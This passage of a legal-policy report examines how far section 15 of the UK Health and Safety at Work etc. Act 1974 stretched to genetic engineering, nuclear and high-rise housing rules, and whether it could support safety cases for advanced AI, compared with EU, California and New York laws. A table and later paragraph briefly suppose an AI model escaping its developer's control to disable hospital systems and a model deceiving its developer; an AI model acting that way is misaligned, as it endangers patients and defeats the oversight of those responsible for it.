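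Andy Stirling and Philip Johnstone, researchers at the University of Sussex, have questioned why Britain supports nuclear power so strongly. They argue that civil nuclear programmes help maintain the skills and suppliers the navy needs for its nuclear submarines. The Taskforce took the government's commitment to both programmes as given. If Stirling and Johnstone are right, a regulator that weighs the benefits of a power station should know how much of the benefit is military, though their argument does not settle how detailed a safety case should be.

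Other critics worry that too little will happen. Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* welcomed the government's plan as a significant step but did not consider it a full framework for expanding nuclear power. *A radical reset*, from the University of Manchester's Dalton Nuclear Institute, found little detail on how the recommendations would work in practice.

Regulators have made most progress on changes that do not need legislation. In *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026), ONR confirmed in March that it was setting up the lead regulator system. By September it had published revised guidance on safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). A consultation on its main assessment principles closed on 18 September. The Nuclear Industry Association's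 *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for their final version.

The government has been slower. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

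The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. In a written answer to an MP in June, the energy minister said that a team was working on the Bill and that the government would introduce it "when Parliamentary time allows" (Shanks, 2026, *Nuclear Power*). In late July, the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers still had to infer its likely contents from the Taskforce's report and the government's response. Ministers do not appear to have introduced the Bill since then.

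## Genetic engineering and high-rise housing: how far the Act stretched

Ministers brought genetic engineering under the 1974 Act by regulations alone, although the technology was only about a year old when Parliament passed the Act. They could do this because their aim was to protect people, but protecting wildlife from modified organisms required another Act, in 1990. After the Grenfell Tower fire, Parliament introduced safety cases for blocks of flats through the Building Safety Act 2022. Section 15 of the 1974 Act could probably have supported part of that scheme, but not all of it.

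### A new science and an existing Act

In 1973 two American scientists, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, combined genes for antibiotic resistance and put them into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. In July 1974, the month the Act became law, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter calling for a halt to some experiments of this kind. They worried about spreading drug resistance and about linking cancer genes to DNA that could copy itself. Nobody had been hurt, and Taylor, in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, contrasts this with most of the history of health and safety, in which progress came only after a disaster.

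A British working party under the botanist Lord Ashby reported in January 1975 that genetic engineering should go ahead with voluntary precautions. According to Russell's *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (1984), it overlooked the 1974 Act. But the Act covered universities, which the old factory rules had not. A second working party, under the bacteriologist Sir Robert Williams, recommended regulations under the Act requiring laboratories to submit planned experiments to a central advisory group.

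HSC published draft regulations in August 1976, on the same day as the Williams report. The regulations would have required people to notify HSE of any activity "intended to alter, or likely to alter" the genetic make-up of an organism. Scientists pointed out that this covered traditional plant breeding and arguably making yoghurt or having children. They also objected that laboratories would report to HSE, leaving the new advisory group with a smaller role than Williams had proposed.

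The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) first met that December and helped HSC write a better definition. Its 19 members included four trade unionists and four people representing the public interest. Laboratories sent it their plans voluntarily while they waited for the regulations, and by mid-February 1978 it had received 102 proposals from 27 centres. When an MP asked why the regulations were taking so long, the employment minister John Grant blamed the need for "extensive consultation" (Hansard, 1978).

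### What the 1978 regulations required

From 1 August 1978, the Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations 1978 required anyone planning a genetic manipulation experiment to notify both HSE and GMAG. GMAG then advised on which of four levels of containment the laboratory should use, and HSE inspected the laboratory before work at the two strictest levels began.

This was much less than a safety case, because the regulations did not require scientists to wait for anyone's acceptance or even to follow GMAG's advice. However, HSE inspectors used GMAG's guidance as the standard for judging whether a laboratory had met the general duties in the 1974 Act. A university that ignored the advice and then had an accident would have found it hard to argue that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

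The comparison with the United States shows how useful the framework Act was. American guidelines bound only researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health or by other government agencies that agreed to apply them. *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) reports that members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. The British regulations covered private companies as well as universities, but they took two years to get from draft to law. Ministers had the power they needed throughout, but HSC had to agree with scientists on what genetic manipulation was.

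### Doubts about the legal basis

The general purposes of the 1974 Act depend heavily on the word "work", and a research student is not normally an employee. The 1978 regulations therefore extended the meaning of "work" to genetic manipulation by any person.

Ministers also extended the meaning of "work" and "at work" in *The Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989*, whose recital cites the power to do so in section 52 of the 1974 Act. Section 3(2) of the Act requires self-employed people to protect others, and the regulations adapted this duty to bind anyone who was neither an employer nor an employee. Ministers can therefore bring more people's activities under the Act by redefining a word that Parliament used in stating its purposes, but this does not add to what the Act protects.

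Another doubt arose because the 1978 regulations covered only making a modified organism, not using one. Grant told MPs that the 1974 Act already protected workers and the public from hazards in using the products, and GMAG expected the Act's duties on manufacturers, importers and suppliers to apply. That was a fair answer on safety, but it meant that HSE had to rely on companies to report large-scale use voluntarily.

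The most serious criticism came from inside HSE. Taylor, the secretary of the committee that replaced GMAG in 1984, wrote in about 1991 that the 1978 regulations had become "technically defective" in law. He did not explain the defect, but he listed it separately from the outdated definition and the failure to cover use. The fault was probably in the regulations rather than in the power to make them, because ministers cited only the 1974 Act when they replaced the regulations in 1989. Ministers had also expressed no public doubt in 1981, when one told MPs that the Act and the regulations together ensured proper containment "so far as possible" (Hansard's *Genetic engineering experiments*).

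The 1989 regulations went further than those of 1978. They covered the use of modified organisms and their release into the environment, as well as their construction. Laboratories had to assess the risks and set up local safety committees, which GMAG's guidance had recommended since 1976. They had to notify HSE before riskier work, and at least 90 days before a release, but could report low-risk work once a year. The regulations also replaced the old definition, which had covered only one way of inserting genes, as Stewart explained in *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*.

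### Why wildlife needed another Act

Taylor described one of the fears about releases, that a crop modified to survive weedkiller might breed with a wild relative and produce a weed that farmers could not kill. Such a weed could spread across the countryside and crowd out other plants without making anyone ill.

Ministers could use the 1974 Act to make a scientist notify HSE of the release of a modified organism, because the organism might harm people. Their power to stop a release only because it might harm other plants was much more doubtful, for the same reasons that the Act is an uncertain base for the environmental rules on chemical sites. Extending the meaning of "work" would not have helped, because the doubt was about whether the Act covered that kind of harm.

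In October 1989, the month ministers made the new regulations, the environment minister David Trippier told MPs that HSE ran most of the controls on releases and that the government was considering greater protection for the environment (Hansard, 1989). The government was responding partly to a report by the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. In December, Trippier said that an environmental protection Bill would "augment" the existing controls (Hansard, 1989).

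Part VI of the *Environmental Protection Act 1990* is meant to avoid damage to the environment from genetically modified organisms that escape or are released, a purpose that section 1 of the 1974 Act lacks. An amendment before the Commons in May 1990 defined "harm" to include harm to the health of living organisms and interference with their ecological systems (Hansard, 1990). Under section 108 of the 1990 Act, people generally have to assess the risk of environmental damage before they import, acquire, release or market a modified organism.

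Ministers could not have used their power to implement European law instead. When the government announced the Bill, the two European directives on modified organisms were still drafts. The one on contained use also covered only micro-organisms, so it would not have supported environmental rules for laboratory plants and animals.

### How the 1992 regulations divided the subject

The two directives became law in Europe in 1990, and Britain carried them out through separate sets of regulations.

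The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 1992 cover work in laboratories and factories. They replaced the 1989 controls on such work on 1 February 1993. Ministers made them after the usual HSC proposal and consultation, using section 15 to protect people and the European Communities Act 1972 to protect the environment.

The *Genetically Modified Organisms (Deliberate Release) Regulations 1992* cover field trials and products. Ministers made them under the Environmental Protection Act and the European power, and did not use section 15 of the 1974 Act. A scientist who wanted to plant a modified crop outdoors had to apply to the Secretary of State for consent, whereas the 1989 regulations had required only notice to HSE.

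Taylor explained that HSE would enforce the genetic modification part of the Environmental Protection Act for the environment department, so that two sets of rules would not bring two inspectors to the same laboratory. Applicants would still deal with a single office.

The current rules still reflect the boundary between the Acts. According to HSE, the 2014 contained use regulations protect both people and the environment from modified micro-organisms, but protect only people from modified plants and animals. For a laboratory that keeps modified fish, the regulations would cover the risk to its staff, while the Environmental Protection Act would cover the risk to a nearby river if the fish escaped.

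The recital of *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* cites paragraph 4(1) of Schedule 3, on licences and consents, which the offshore and railway safety case regulations never mention. This shows that drafters were willing to cite the paragraph in other regulations under the 1974 Act, which makes it a little more likely that they left it out of the safety case rules on purpose.

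### Safety cases for blocks of flats

On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread through the building's external cladding and killed 72 people. The government commissioned an independent review by Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE. Her final report of May 2018 made more than 50 recommendations, including a new regulator to oversee how companies build and manage buildings like Grenfell Tower, according to LexisNexis' *Higher-risk building regime*. The Building Safety Act became law on 28 April 2022.

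The safety case duty applies in England to occupied residential buildings that have at least two homes and are at least 18 metres high or seven storeys tall. It falls on the "principal accountable person", usually the landlord or management company responsible for the structure and outside of the building. Section 85 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* requires this person to prepare a safety case report as soon as reasonably practicable. The report must contain:

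- any assessment of the building safety risks that an accountable person has made
- a brief description of the steps taken to manage those risks

The government's guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, limits "building safety risks" to structural failure and the spread of fire or smoke. A landlord would have to explain how the fire doors and outside walls would stop a kitchen fire from spreading, but not what it does to prevent falls on an icy path.

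The report works differently from an offshore safety case, which the regulator must accept before a platform can operate. Wedlake Bell's *Building Safety Act* explains that the regulator calls for the report when the landlord applies for a building assessment certificate. A landlord must register a building before people live there, but thousands of people already lived in tall buildings when the duty began. Closing each building until the regulator had accepted its report would have made the residents homeless. The landlord must display the certificate in the building, and the regulator can take enforcement action against landlords who do not comply.

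### Why ministers did not use section 15

Section 15 could probably have supported a basic version of this duty. A company that lets flats runs a business, so ministers could have argued that dangerous cladding on its building was a risk arising from work. They could also have made the duty depend on HSE's approval, as they had for oil platforms.

The argument weakens the further a danger is from anyone's work. The long title of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* refers to protecting others from risks "in connection with the activities of persons at work". In some blocks the residents own the management company, and unpaid neighbours run it. A fire may start because a resident has overloaded a socket. The Building Safety Act also requires residents not to create a significant risk of a fire spreading or the structure failing. Ministers could perhaps have used section 52 of the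 1974 Act to treat the unpaid neighbours as "at work", as they had done with research students. Treating people as at work because they live in a flat would have been much harder to defend.

Parliament had also treated building standards as a separate subject in 1974. The Act's long title refers to amending "the law relating to building regulations", which was done in a different part of the Act from section 15. Much of the law on buildings and fire safety also dates from after 1974, and the Act's powers generally cannot amend it. Safety case regulations under section 15 would therefore have had to fit around the existing fire safety rules for blocks of flats, even where the two overlapped.

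The government also wanted more than safety cases. The *Building Safety Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* cover changes to building control, the cost of repairing unsafe buildings, construction products, the competence of architects and a scheme for complaints about new homes. Ministers could not have used section 15 to set up an ombudsman or decide whether leaseholders should pay to replace cladding. Since Parliament had to pass an Act for these changes anyway, ministers had little reason to put the safety case duty in separate regulations under a law about work. MPs would also have had no chance to amend those regulations, though the duty mattered a great deal to residents.

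### The regulator in 2026

The Building Safety Act created the Building Safety Regulator as part of HSE. Its job went well beyond HSE's usual work, because it also oversaw the safety and performance of all buildings in England and advised ministers on building regulations. It reported to the housing secretary for this work, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Building Safety Act*.

On 27 January 2026 the regulator left HSE and became a separate public body under the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. Ministers made the change through regulations they had signed on 7 January (Allen, *Building Safety Regulator*, 2026). The government called the move a step towards a single construction regulator, which the Grenfell Tower Inquiry had recommended (*BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator*). On the same day, ministers began work to make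 the regulator "more proportionate" while keeping safety standards high (UK Parliament, *Building Safety*, 2026).

HSE therefore no longer regulates the safety of high-rise homes. Its brief role there owed more to its experience of safety cases than to the legal reach of the 1974 Act.

### Other Acts that extended or applied section 15

The amendment notes to section 15 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* list two more Acts, besides those on offshore safety and railways:

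- The Coal Industry Act 1994, which prepared for the privatisation of British Coal, extended section 15 from 31 October 1994.
- The Activity Centres (Young Persons' Safety) Act 1995 gave ministers power to apply section 15(7), on where an offence counts as committed.

The 1995 Act provided for the licensing of outdoor activity centres after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. It gave ministers a separate power to make licensing rules, so it borrowed only one subsection of section 15 of the 1974 Act. Ministers could probably have set up a similar scheme under the 1974 Act, because instructors at a commercial centre are at work, their work puts the children at risk, and Schedule 3 expressly allows licensing.

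### When ministers needed a new Act

Parliament sometimes passed an Act for reasons other than a gap in the section 15 power. The table shows what section 15 could and could not do.

| What ministers wanted to do | Whether section 15 was enough | Act that Parliament passed |
|---|---|---|
| Make laboratories give notice of genetic experiments | Yes | None |
| Protect wildlife from modified organisms | No, because the purpose was outside section 1 | Environmental Protection Act 1990 |
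| Replace offshore and railway laws, including some passed after 1974 | No, because those laws were not yet "existing statutory provisions" | Offshore Safety Act 1992; Railways Act 1993 |
| Raise the maximum penalties for safety offences | No, because regulations can only restrict them | Offshore Safety Act 1992; Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 |
| Set up a separate nuclear regulator with wider functions | No | Energy Act 2013 |
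| Introduce safety cases for flats as part of a wider housing reform | Only in part | Building Safety Act 2022 |
| License outdoor activity centres | Probably | Activity Centres (Young Persons' Safety) Act 1995 |

The strictest limit on regulations under the Act is their purpose. If a rule protects something outside section 1, ministers need another power to make it, however urgent the danger and however carefully they consult. A later statute can also block regulations, but Parliament can solve this with a short provision adding that statute to the list that section 15 regulations may change. The rule on penalties is just as clear, although it has mattered less since the 2008 Act.

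A change of regulator is a weaker reason for a new Act, because ministers can often change the regulator by regulations or by order. They need an Act to create a new public body, or to give a regulator work that has little to do with the 1974 Act's general purposes, such as deciding how builders should design new homes.

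## AI framework laws compared with the 1974 Act

Britain has no Act written for advanced AI, but the 1974 Act already covers AI that people use at work. Section 15 could probably also support a duty on AI developers to produce a safety case, as long as the duty concerned danger to people's health or safety. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York cover more kinds of harm, but none makes the developer of an advanced general-purpose model wait for a regulator to accept its safety case.

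### AI at work under the existing law

Most health and safety law sets goals without prescribing methods, so it applies "regardless of the technology being used", according to HSE's statement *AI and HSE's regulatory remit*. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risks, including cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. For example, a warehouse that buys a robot forklift must consider what happens if the robot fails to recognise a person, just as it would consider brake failure. HSE also oversees AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery, under product safety law.

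HSE has studied about 250 cases of AI in development or use, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. Some systems plan maintenance or monitor workers, and others control vehicles and industrial processes. If a chemical company let AI control a process that could cause a major accident, the company would have to address the AI's role in its safety report.

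Section 6 of the 1974 Act also requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to ensure that it is safe. In June 2018 the government told the House of Lords, in a written answer reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament, that this "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software" and that suppliers must develop their own tests to demonstrate that their products are safe. This is a little like a safety case, except that no regulator has to see the results before the product goes on sale. The government was later asked what tests had been done on AI software for the Department for Work and Pensions, which oversees HSE. Its reply, also on Parallel Parliament, did not describe any.

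A court might read section 6 more narrowly than the government does. Section 53 limits articles for use at work to "plant" and its components, and defines plant to include "any machinery, equipment or appliance". Software that steers a forklift easily fits this definition, but a chatbot that drafts emails is a less obvious example of equipment.

HSE's plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the law applies to AI. The version of its statement dated 31 December 2025 did not include this. HSE is also researching how leaving some of their thinking to AI affects people's performance in major hazard industries. In April 2026 the minister Stephen Timms told an MP that HSE was helping to develop benchmarks and international standards (Parallel Parliament's *Construction and Logistics* (2026)). HSE lists no proposal for AI regulations under section 15.

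### Whether section 15 could support an AI safety case

No court or minister appears to have considered whether section 15 of the 1974 Act would let ministers stop companies releasing a powerful new AI model in Britain until the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had accepted a safety case for it. The answer therefore depends on how one reads the Act.

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* provides the legal powers for AI safety case rules. Schedule 3 allows regulations to prohibit "any operation", which could include releasing a model. Paragraph 1(5) also allows requirements about research connected with an operation or with making plant, so the rules could cover experiments before release. Section 15(4)(a) allows a body other than HSE to approve the safety case.

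The Act's purposes are the harder test to meet. Section 1(1)(b) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* covers risks to the public's health or safety that arise from or "in connection with" people's work. A developer's engineers are at work when they train and release a model, and section 1(3) also includes risks from the way the company conducts its business. The table applies these words to several kinds of harm.

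| What an AI model might do | Within the general purposes? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a robot into a warehouse worker | Yes | The worker is at work |
| Escape its developer's control and disable a hospital's systems | Probably | The danger to patients comes from the developer's work |
| Help a terrorist make a biological weapon | Arguably | The public's health is at risk, but through someone else's crime |
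| Make a user's mental illness worse at home | Arguably | This is harm to health, but a long way from the workplace |
| Steal $1 billion without hurting anyone | No | The loss is only financial |
| Reject job applicants because of their race | No | The harm is to their rights |
| Mislead voters before an election | No | The harm is to the democratic process |

The terrorist example is difficult because the 1974 Act deals expressly with criminal misuse only in section 1(1)(c), which mentions preventing the unlawful acquisition and use of dangerous substances. A company could argue that Parliament would have mentioned other kinds of misuse if it had wanted ministers to regulate them. It could add that a model is not a "substance", which section 53 defines as a solid, liquid, gas or vapour. The government could answer that the words "in connection with" are broad, and that the company's own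 work gave the terrorist the means. The government probably has the better argument, but a court could disagree.

The example of the home user raises doubt about whether the 1974 Act's original purposes cover such a case. Parliament removed that doubt for piped gas with the Gas Act 1986, which added a purpose of protecting the public from the dangers of the gas, even though the people who supplied it were at work. This suggests that ministers did not want to rely on the original purposes for danger in the home, though it does not prove that those purposes fell short.

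The regulation of genetic engineering is a more helpful precedent, because ministers used the 1974 Act for a new science before it had hurt anyone. That research took place in British laboratories, however, while many leading AI developers are American. The import powers in Schedule 3 apply to "articles or substances" brought into the country, and these words do not easily cover a model running on a server in Texas. Ministers would have to regulate what the company did in Britain, such as offering the model to customers.

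Section 15 could therefore probably support a requirement for safety cases about threats to life and health, but not a general AI law. A developer might have to separate these threats from other harms in its risk assessment. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and banks would be only partly within the regulator's remit.

### The EU's delegated acts and code of practice

Of the foreign laws, the EU AI Act of 2024 is the closest to a framework Act. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the environment, and to support the EU's internal market. It can therefore deal with biased recruitment software and other harms that the 1974 Act leaves out.

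The European Commission can change parts of the EU AI Act through "delegated acts", which resemble regulations made under a Henry VIII power. For example, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that figure as technology improves. It can also add to a list of high-risk uses of AI, but only within eight areas, such as education and employment. Adding a dangerous use in any other area would need new legislation. Schedule 3 to the 1974 Act avoids this problem because its list is not exhaustive.

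EU lawmakers have more control over delegated acts than MPs have over most health and safety regulations. The Commission must consult experts from the member states. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has at least three months to object before the change takes effect. They can also withdraw the Commission's power to make these acts.

Much of the detail of the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful models is in a voluntary code of practice. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, an online post, notes that the EU Act requires developers to evaluate their models and assess the risks but does not strictly require a safety framework, which comes from the code. Developers that sign the code also send the Commission a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. This report is similar to a safety case, but developers do not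 need the Commission to accept it before they release the model. The Commission can later require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but, as with British chemical plants, the regulator has to justify stopping the activity.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Unlike the New York law, it gives the state agency responsible no broad power to make rules, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A state department recommends updates to the law's main definitions each year, but only the legislature can enact them. This keeps control with elected politicians, but the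 definitions may fall behind the technology, as Britain's old factory laws did.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to follow California's law more closely. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 a new state office had opened registration for developers and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law.

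The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers of models above the training threshold must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

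The RAISE Act contains two of the three duties that make up a British safety case regime. A large developer must set out how it controls the risks, and can face a penalty if it does not follow its own framework. But no official has to accept the framework. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" to operate, but this only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so a developer with a weak safety framework could still operate legally.

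Section 1429 of the Act lets the state office make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It specifically mentions further reporting and publication requirements, including sending frameworks to the office. In September 2026 the governor said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It is doubtful that section 1429 allows this. A power to implement a transparency law is a weak basis for telling companies how to build their systems, and an even weaker one for banning a release until the office is satisfied, so New York would probably need another Act.

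The table compares the main parts of each law.

| | 1974 Act | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Health and safety linked to work, with later additions | Internal market, health, safety and fundamental rights | Transparency about catastrophic risks | Transparency about catastrophic risks |
| Subjects that rules may cover | Open-ended list in Schedule 3 | Specific powers in separate articles | Recognising equivalent federal reporting rules | Implementing the Act, including extra reporting |
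| Who proposes changes | The safety regulators or the minister | The European Commission | Legislators, with advice from a state department | The state office for rules, legislators for the Act |
| Power to amend legislation | Ministers can amend older safety laws | The Commission can amend thresholds and some lists | None | None |
| Consultation on rules | Always includes HSE or another safety regulator | Experts from member states | No broad rule-making power | The Act names nobody |
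| Legislators' control of rules | Either House can usually annul them | Parliament or Council can block them in advance | No broad rule-making power | No veto in the Act |
| Main maximum penalty | Unlimited fine and two years in prison | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for general-purpose models | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

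The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York counts as a large developer. A federal law could also override both state laws, and an order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Parliament does not face that problem when it passes an enabling power for Great Britain.

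### A voluntary accord

The White House took a different approach in September 2026 with a voluntary accord. Such an accord can take effect quickly because nobody has to pass a law or consult on regulations.

The White House accord has no enabling power behind it, so officials cannot turn it into binding rules or prosecute a company for leaving it. The Robens committee also favoured voluntary codes, but wanted them alongside legal duties and official enforcement.

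The US government can still put pressure on companies without a new law. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the release of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay another, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The advocacy group called this a "de facto" licensing scheme. Under a statutory regime, companies would know in advance what they had to prove.

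### Proposals for statutory safety cases

*Simple summary of AI Safety laws* makes the proposal closest to the British model. It recommends that developers publish safety cases and let the AI Security Institute evaluate every model before release. The Institute would have a statutory basis, the power to delay or block a release, and the ability to update its standards through secondary legislation. This would combine the acceptance duty of the offshore regulations with a power like that in section 15 of the 1974 Act.

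*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* starts from the frameworks that developers already write. It proposes an independent body with statutory authority to set and enforce standards, and suggests requiring licences before release as one way to enforce them. Full regulation would be introduced in phases. An existing regulator could take on the new role, much as HSE took on offshore safety.

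Anthropic, a leading AI developer, asked for part of this in June 2026, when it called on Congress to require independent safety testing and let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. The rules would apply at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of New York's threshold, to companies with high AI revenue or research spending. A power to block is weaker than an acceptance duty, because if the government did nothing, the AI company could presumably go ahead, whereas an oil company has to wait for acceptance.

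A bill in Congress relies on auditors instead. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance with the bill, a public register and compulsory incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that a federal watchdog would report each year on whether auditors were still independent of the companies. It concludes, however, that the government could "see a lot" but act only on large events.

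Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is the main difference from a safety case, in which an offshore operator must persuade the regulator that its precautions are good enough. A New York developer must describe its precautions honestly and follow them, but it can do both even if the precautions are too weak.

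### Immature methods, wide powers and industry influence

Critics can reasonably object that nobody yet knows how to write a reliable safety case for an advanced model. Engineers can test a shut-off valve and estimate how often it will fail, but they have no comparable record for a model that might deceive its developer. Even for ordinary workplaces, HSE describes benchmarks for AI as still developing. A regulator could give the public false confidence by accepting a poor safety case, but rejecting every case would in effect ban new models.

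This is a strong objection to acceptance, but a weaker one to requiring the analysis. If a company cannot explain why its model is safe, the regulator still learns something useful. HSE also had to decide offshore cases under disputed standards, but its inspectors could draw on decades of experience with fires and explosions.

Wide rule-making powers risk weak parliamentary control, and the problem is worse for AI because a minister with a broad power over it could affect what software millions of people use for work, study and political debate. Clear purposes would limit that power, and requiring Parliament to approve major rules in advance would be a more useful check than letting it annul them later. Both measures would slow rule-making somewhat.

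Industry influence is already visible in the laws that have passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. According to the legislative findings in New York's Act, the major developers had already adopted the frameworks voluntarily. Khan (2026) records in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders.

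Companies have the technical knowledge that regulators need, and British operators write their own safety cases. Relying on companies in this way is more dangerous when they also shape the standard for judging those safety cases. A general power to make rules lets a regulator raise that standard later, although the industry can lobby over the rulemaking too.

### Lessons from the British regimes

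The 1974 Act lets ministers make regulations, but it also imposes general duties that apply where no regulations exist, which is why HSE can deal with workplace AI today. AI laws in California and New York mostly require developers to disclose their plans and follow them. If an unforeseen danger fell outside a developer's framework, a general duty to keep people safe would let a regulator act while officials worked on detailed rules.

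British ministers also introduced safety cases in stages. The 1984 rules for chemical plants required only a report, and formal acceptance became a requirement eight years later, for offshore installations. An AI law could do the same by requiring only safety cases at first and letting regulations require acceptance once the methods improved. Its enabling power would need to cover acceptance from the start, as section 15(4)(a) did. New York's enabling power probably does not cover acceptance.

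Lawmakers should be careful about who they allow to accept safety cases. Railtrack's power to judge its customers' safety cases became hard to defend after the Ladbroke Grove crash. An AI auditor that depends on a few developers for its income would face a similar conflict of interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that private assurers can never substitute for public authority.

A regulator also needs enough experts to judge what it receives. HSE had to compete with oil companies for offshore specialists. New York's governor announced the new office's first full-time employee in September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect. A regulator needs fewer people to read reports than to decide whether to accept safety cases, which is another reason to introduce the duties in stages.

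The comparison with Britain is weakest for what happens after the regulator accepts a safety case. An oil platform stays in one place, and its operator controls who works on it and what equipment they use. A customer may connect an AI model to tools that its developer never tested it with. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy and modify it. HSE can suspend a safety case and have a platform shut down, but no regulator can recall every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For such models, the regulator's decision before release matters more than it does offshore, and the regulator has to make it with less evidence.
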